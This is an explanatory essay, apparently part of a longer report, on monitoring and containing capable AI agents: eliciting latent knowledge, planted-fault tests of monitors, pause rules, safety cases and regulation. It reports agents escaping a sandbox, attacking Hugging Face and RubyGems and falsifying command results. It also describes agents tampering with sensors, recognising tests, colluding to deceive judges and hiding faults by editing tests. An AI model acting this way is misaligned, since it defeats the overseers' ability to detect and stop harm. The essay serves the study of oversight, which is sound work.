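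*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It assumes that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes every program a computer can run, with input that might be as complex as the state of the world. It argues that strict containment would require simulating that program, which is infeasible in theory and in practice.

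These proofs concern all possible programs, but a developer only has to judge one. A program that prints the date and stops, for example, will clearly never upload login keys. Programmers can also ensure that software always finishes by writing it in a restricted form, such as with a fixed limit on how often each loop repeats. No checker could judge every program that fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, but the laptop's owner can still find out what it is running today.

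A checker can also be useful without judging every program correctly. It could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. Such a checker would block many harmless programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

Containment doesn't always require a prediction either. If an agent runs on a computer with no network connection, its operator doesn't have to simulate the agent to know that it can't upload a file over the internet. But a useful agent has to give its results to someone, who might then run harmful code that the agent wrote or follow its harmful advice.

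For today's language models, the number of possible prompts is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. These models perform a fixed amount of computation for each token, and their operators can limit the number of tokens, so the model's part of every run ends. In principle, a developer could test a model's response to every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so no one could test them all. The developer would also need an exact definition of harm, which nobody has.

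The impossibility proofs are therefore weak evidence about any particular agent. A stronger objection is that developers don't currently build agents in a way that lets anyone check them. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) examine how the principles used to assure other high-risk computer systems might apply to AI, and argue that testing alone is insufficient. The reply that a particular system can be built to be checked will be much more convincing once someone has built a highly capable one that way.

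Hudson (2025), in *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals*, instead defines an agent's goals so that it doesn't care whether anyone is monitoring it. Such an agent would have no reason to hide from its monitors, which would remove the biggest difference between it and AlphaZero. But defining a goal on paper is much easier than training a neural network to have exactly that goal, and developers would still need to confirm that the training had worked.

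### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge is known for the point that, in general, nobody can predict exactly what a much smarter agent will do in a field without being about as smart in that field. For example, someone who could predict every move AlphaZero would make could play those moves and be as strong as AlphaZero.

People can often predict the outcome even when they can't predict the agent's actions. A beginner who can't guess any of AlphaZero's moves can be almost certain that it will beat her. An operator might expect a capable agent to fix the billing bug without knowing which lines it will change.

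Such predictions depend on knowing the agent's goal. The beginner knows that AlphaZero is trying to win, but an operator may be wrong about what an agent is trying to do. That mistake matters more when the agent is more capable, because it will be better at achieving its actual goal. Predictions about outcomes can also fail in unusual situations. Anyone who knew only KataGo's results against professionals would have confidently but wrongly expected it to beat a program that loses to amateurs.

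An operator can also predict some of an agent's moves without being as capable as the agent. If she has a copy of it, she can run the copy on the same input in a sealed environment and watch what it does. But the copy may recognise the test and behave differently, and she can't tell just from seeing the next move what it will lead to.

### Checking work that nobody could have done

If observers can check an agent's work afterwards, they don't have to predict it, and checking is often much easier. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes about a minute. Machine-checked proofs, described earlier, let people check even mathematics that no person could have produced.

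The advantage is largest when someone claims that a particular fault exists. If a monitor reports a backdoor in a program and supplies the input that triggers it, a reviewer can check the claim by running the program on that input. But to confirm that a program has no backdoor, the reviewer has to rule out every input that might trigger one. Safety questions are usually of this harder kind, because an operator wants to know that an agent has done nothing harmful.

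Debate is meant to replace a question that is hard to judge with one that is easy to judge. If one agent claims that a program is safe, a second agent looks for a fault, and the judge only has to check the fault it points to. This works only if the second agent can find the fault and is willing to report it. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that agents may be better at arguing for some views than for others, whether or not those views are true.

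### When the agent controls the sensors

All of these checks rely on evidence that a capable agent may be able to change. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem. In its central example, quoted in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then use it to search for actions that lead to predictions people like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks good whatever is really happening.

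Suppose an agent guards a painting while the painting's owner watches through a camera. The video shows a painting on a wall whether the agent's plan stops a thief or tapes a photograph of the painting over the lens. To predict the video under the second plan, a model has to represent the photograph somewhere in its network. The owner would like the model to report this information about the tampering.

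In control engineering terms, the agent can change the matrix C, which determines how the sensor reading depends on the state. Once the photograph covers the lens, the video is the same whether or not the painting is there, so no analysis of it can tell the owner which is true, just as no one can work out a car's position from its speedometer alone. The information is still in the network, so the owner has to get it from there.

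The obvious approach is to train a second program, a reporter, to read the network's activations and answer questions such as "Is the painting still there?", using correct answers that people supply for cases they can judge from the video. Two kinds of reporter would score perfectly on those cases. The first reports what the model represents as true, and the second predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases, so the training data doesn't favor the first kind over the second.

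If the agent's knowledge is in terms unfamiliar to people, even an honest reporter has to translate it. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks, and warns that people can't be sure of recovering information that a system has but they don't.

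Developers could stage some tampering. If they cover the camera lens with a photograph in a thousand training cases, they know the right answers and can penalise a reporter that answers as if the video were real. This should rule out the crudest dishonest reporters. But a reporter could also pass by learning to recognise photographs on lenses, and then fail when the agent tampers with the camera in a way nobody staged. Probes could likewise fail on deception too subtle for people to label.

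Extra sensors would help if the agent couldn't fool all of them. A scale behind the painting would register its removal even with the camera lens covered, so the agent would have to get around the scale too. A record outside the agents' reach would have exposed the command results that some agents falsified in the July attack. More independent evidence will probably remain useful against more capable agents, but it is less useful if one agent can reach all the sensors or predict which ones people will look at.

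Another possibility is to look for the model's knowledge without using human answers. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* mentions the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should scale to superhuman systems. One such method looks for a direction in the activations that assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation, as beliefs about truth should. Since nobody has to know which statements are true, human ignorance doesn't limit the method directly. But what a person would believe is usually consistent in the same way, so the search may again find that instead of what the model knows. The work on AlphaZero shows that methods without human labels can find something useful in a superhuman network, but it can't show that they would find the truth in an agent that had learned to mislead people.

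In a talk announced in Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that even if we could recover a model's knowledge only in the most straightforward cases, that would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely. In these cases, there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person. One example is a photograph taped over a camera lens, since anyone would understand an honest report of it. The AlphaZero concept that its discoverers couldn't define is a harder case, because even an honest reporter would have trouble describing it.

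## Deciding whether an agent can be observed well enough to run

Researchers may need years to find a reliable way of extracting what an advanced model knows. Meanwhile, someone has to approve or refuse each new deployment and training run. Suppose the company with the billing program wants its agent to deploy bug fixes without a programmer checking them, and the head of risk has to decide whether to allow it. She can list the harms that monitoring must catch, work out where each would show up, measure how often the monitor catches them, and decide beforehand which results would lead her to stop the agent.

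### Harms and where they would show

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned. Those headings are too broad to test, so the head of risk writes down specific events:

| Harm | Where it would show | How the monitor could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes a test to hide a fault | File edits, written reasoning | The agent describes the change as a correction |
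| It sends customers' data to an outside server | System calls, network traffic | The data leaves through a service the agent may use |
| It passes forbidden work to another agent | Messages between agents | The agents use a channel that nobody records |
| It adds a subtle security hole | Written reasoning, perhaps activations | The agent never writes down its purpose |

The security hole is the hardest to deal with. Reviewers can see the edit but may not recognise the flaw. If the company rents its model, it can't read the activations and may not receive the full reasoning. She therefore has no oversight surface to rely on for this harm, so she blocks the agent from changing code that handles logins or payments. She moves the other three harms on to testing.

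### A test with 200 planted failures

In the case of the altered tests, the agent will make about 20,000 changes a year, and about one in 1,000 hid a fault in trials, so she expects 20 hidden faults a year. The company can tolerate one of these reaching customers, so the monitor must catch at least 19 of the 20, or 95%. She also sets a limit on false alarms.

Her team plants 200 hidden faults in records of the agent's work, and the monitor catches 194, or 97%. She still can't be sure the monitor passes, because the result may be partly luck. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true detection rates compatible with the result, runs from 93.6% to 98.9%, so the true rate could be below 95%.

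For the whole interval to lie above 95%, the monitor could miss at most three of the 200 planted faults. A monitor with a true detection rate of 97% would pass only about 15% of the time, so a monitor that is good enough would usually fail a test this small. With 1,000 planted faults, the monitor could miss up to 36, and the same monitor would pass about 88% of the time.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the planted faults are easier to find than real ones. Suppose 150 of the 200 planted faults were crude and 50 were subtle, and the monitor caught all the crude ones and 44 of the subtle ones. Its detection rate for subtle faults is then 88%, with an interval from 76 to 95%. The team could have raised the overall score to 99% just by planting more crude faults, so she should set a separate requirement for subtle ones.

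Planted faults test the monitor, but the team could also test the agent by staging opportunities to misbehave, called honeypots, and seeing whether it takes them. UK AISI reports that experts disagree about whether evidence from honeypots is meaningful, partly because an agent may recognise a honeypot.

She should also have the team repeat the test with the agent's written reasoning removed. If the monitor then catches only 140 of the 200 faults, her approval depends on that reasoning staying readable and honest, and she should record this as a condition of the approval.

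### Rules that stop the run

If she chooses the passing score after seeing the result, colleagues who want to launch can argue that 93% is close enough. She therefore writes the rules down before the test:

- She refuses the deployment if the monitor misses more than 36 of 1,000 planted faults, or fails the separate requirement for subtle ones.
- The software pauses the agent if part of its record is missing or data goes to an unapproved address.
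- Her approval ends when the company changes the model or the monitor, and the team repeats the test.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor whose most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue when nobody yet understands what the agent is doing.

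OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern, so almost an hour could pass before anyone pauses the run. OpenAI later said that it can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command, so most of the delay comes from investigation. The software can pause the billing agent before people investigate, because a bug fix can usually wait an hour.

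The company can also replay a past incident through its monitor. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI did this with the July attack. Its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July. A replay also can't show how quickly people would respond. In the September incident described earlier, the run continued for hours after a person started reviewing the alert.

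Somebody must have the authority to stop the agent. Help Net Security reports that, in an analysis of AI companies' internal oversight by Oxford and SaferAI researchers, one named role can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but the public record doesn't identify anyone who can withdraw it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists logging, monitoring, release decisions and override controls among the things a company's own auditors could check. For the billing agent, these auditors could confirm that the pause works and that the person responsible has used it in a drill.

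### Preventing an approval from going out of date

An approval depends on properties of the agent that may change. *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on, measure those properties regularly, report changes and forecast whether the properties will last. It warns that safety arguments may otherwise "silently expire". In the billing example, the head of risk could repeat the test without written reasoning for every new model. If the gap between the results with and without reasoning shrinks because the monitor has become worse at using the reasoning, she will know early that one of her conditions is failing.

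Taylor and his co-authors also recommend preserving oversight by design. They advise developers to avoid training on the most informative and fragile sources of evidence, so that these can serve as independent checks. For example, a developer who has penalised bad intentions in a model's reasoning needs another source of evidence that the training hasn't affected and that wouldn't fail for the same reason. They also recommend keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, and saving enough of the record to reproduce worrying behaviour.

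One proposal is for developers to use several existing monitoring methods together now, and to fund research on fallbacks such as honesty training and better ways of reading activations. Combining methods helps only to the extent that they fail on different cases. Two monitors that each miss 20% of bad actions would together miss 4% if their failures were independent, but still 20% if they always missed the same ones.

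These recommendations would improve almost any approval process, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitoring. However, neither document sets a minimum level of monitorability below which an approver should refuse to let an agent run. She has to derive that minimum from the harm she can tolerate.

### Safety cases before training

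She could set out her reasoning as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the billing agent, she might claim that no more than one hidden fault a year will reach customers. She would support this with the expected 20 faults and the measured detection rate, and list the assumptions that the planted faults resemble real ones and that the agent's reasoning stays readable. A critic could then challenge a particular step instead of a general assurance that the agent is safe.

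*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That moves the decision earlier, to a point when the model has no customers but may already be able to attack other companies.

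The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should:

- track how often a model recognises tests, and set levels that would block the run
- keep the model's written reasoning away from the automated graders used in training
- store transcripts where nobody can alter them
- run a live monitor that misses few bad actions and can automatically pause a run

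The guidelines address several failures seen in 2026, including falsified transcripts, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of the finished model. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the complexity that new abilities bring makes such cases hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

By November, OpenAI had extended parts of the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its process can stop a model. The company still sets its own standards and judges whether it has met them. Its internal safety group "may" review these decisions, under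 the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### What NIST found missing

An outside standard would make it harder for a company to choose an easy test for itself. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked at how organisations monitor AI after release, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

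They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Participants reported a general lack of trusted standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others didn't know what to do after detecting an anomaly. The head of risk can use the four steps to answer these questions for one agent, but another company could answer them differently, and the results would be hard to compare.

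Rao and colleagues also report the problem of divided records described earlier, and add that privacy promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing the records they hold. Their publication, NIST AI 800-4, describes these problems but sets no requirements for companies to meet.

### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act sets requirements mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the systems effectively, which includes detecting anomalies, interpreting output correctly and stopping the system. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, which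 the Act calls post-market monitoring.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 changed their start dates. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, have applied since August 2025.

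Gauci (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that the Act makes post-market monitoring compulsory, although NIST found no validated methods for doing it. He expects that closing this gap will take European technical standards and clearer guidance. Until those exist, a company could keep every log for six months and file a monitoring plan without measuring what its monitor misses. The billing agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, so the head of risk would still have to set her own detection rate.

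### Capability and scrutability

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability, or how well people can examine an AI system. They connect this to accountability and begin with the incidents of 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and independent researchers discovered the attack months later.

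Monitoring matters for accountability even when the damage is small. If the billing agent overcharges a thousand customers, the company can refund them. But if the agent's record doesn't show why it overcharged them, a court would struggle to decide whether the company gave bad instructions, the developer sold a faulty model or an outsider tampered with the agent.

Taken literally, the principle would block any model that is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Better pretraining alone may make models harder to monitor, as described earlier, so this rule could stop most progress. A more workable version would let a developer lose one source of evidence if it could still detect the relevant harms at the required rate using the others. Better behaviour wouldn't justify the loss, because the developer needs monitoring to confirm that behaviour has improved. Axios' *AI models are becoming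 unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor.

A developer that requires readable reasoning might have to give up a faster design, or accept the extra computation of a smaller model that reasons for longer. Monitoring also takes computation. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors, which would add $2 million to a $10 million bill. That expense is much easier to justify for a company whose agents could break into a hospital's computer systems than for one whose agents summarise meetings.

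Small firms have a different problem, because much of the cost of testing is fixed. If each planted fault takes an hour to write and check at $100 an hour, a test with 1,000 faults costs $100,000, whether the company runs one agent or 10,000. Shared collections of test cases would help, though agents might learn to recognise them. A small firm could also rely on its supplier's tests if it uses the agent in conditions similar to those the supplier tested.

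Privacy problems are harder to solve by spending more money. The records that show whether an agent misused customers' data often contain that data. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry's shared trace format to specify from the start what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it. Such limits expose less of the data but also leave investigators with less to examine.

A company that accepts all these drawbacks may lose business to one that doesn't. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure among the barriers to monitoring. Law can reduce the problem within a market. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Such laws do little about a rival that trains an unmonitorable model elsewhere and uses it internally, which is one reason some developers want international agreements.

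### Scaling monitoring to risk

Companies could reduce the cost by matching monitoring to risk, as Srikumar and Nguyen recommend. They say companies now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. They propose that the level of detail a company logs should also depend on how much harm an agent could do. They compare this with computer-network security, where operators may log one data packet in 1,000 and watch the riskiest parts of the network more closely.

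Suppose a company has 1,000 equally active agents and sorts them into three tiers:

| Tier | Agents | Share of actions the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 900 | 1% |
| Medium risk | 90 | 20% |
| High risk | 10 | 100% |

The monitor reads 3.7% of all actions. If reading every action would add 20% to the computing bill, reading this share adds about 0.7%. In the low-risk tier, however, the monitor leaves 99 of every 100 bad actions unread, which is acceptable only if a single bad action there can't do much damage.

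Agents therefore have to be sorted into the right tiers. The July attack started in a benchmark, which sounds like a low-risk task, but the agents were skilled at hacking and found a way onto the internet. According to AISI's primer, potential harm depends on an agent's access as well as the stakes of its task. A company that assigned tiers by what an agent could reach if it ignored its instructions would have put those agents in the highest tier. A superintelligent agent might reach almost anything connected to its environment, so it would always belong in the highest tier, and tiering would save nothing.

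Some people argue that companies should restrict agents instead of watching them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only for failures somebody has predicted, while monitoring can catch others. They are right about unexpected failures, but restrictions suit failures like the security hole in the billing program, which the head of risk could predict but couldn't monitor. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

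### Rules for a system that nobody can interpret

Most of these rules would not require assessors to refuse an agent whose behaviour they could not interpret. NIST AI 800-4 and the recommendations in *Loss of Oversight* are voluntary. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company could truthfully report that it doesn't understand its model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for those with Critical capability. These levels depend on what a model can do, so a model that conceals its abilities could be rated too low.

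Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement. Under it, overseers must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output correctly, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". Interpreting an output is also easier than understanding how a system produced it. A loan officer may know what a credit score means without knowing why the system gave it. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market or goes into service, so Article 14 wouldn't stop a training run.

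Under OpenAI's rule for urgent alerts, teams would be expected to pause a run if the monitor raised an alert and they couldn't understand the agent's behaviour well enough to show that the alert was false. The rule has no effect if the agent never triggers an alert, and OpenAI can change it.

An approver can adopt a stricter rule and count any harm that nobody can test for as a failed test. She would often have to apply this rule to a superintelligent agent. People or weaker models would write the planted failures, so even if a monitor caught all 1,000, she would still know little about failures that the test writers could not have thought of. She could refuse to run the agent, or isolate it and give it only work such as machine-checked proofs.
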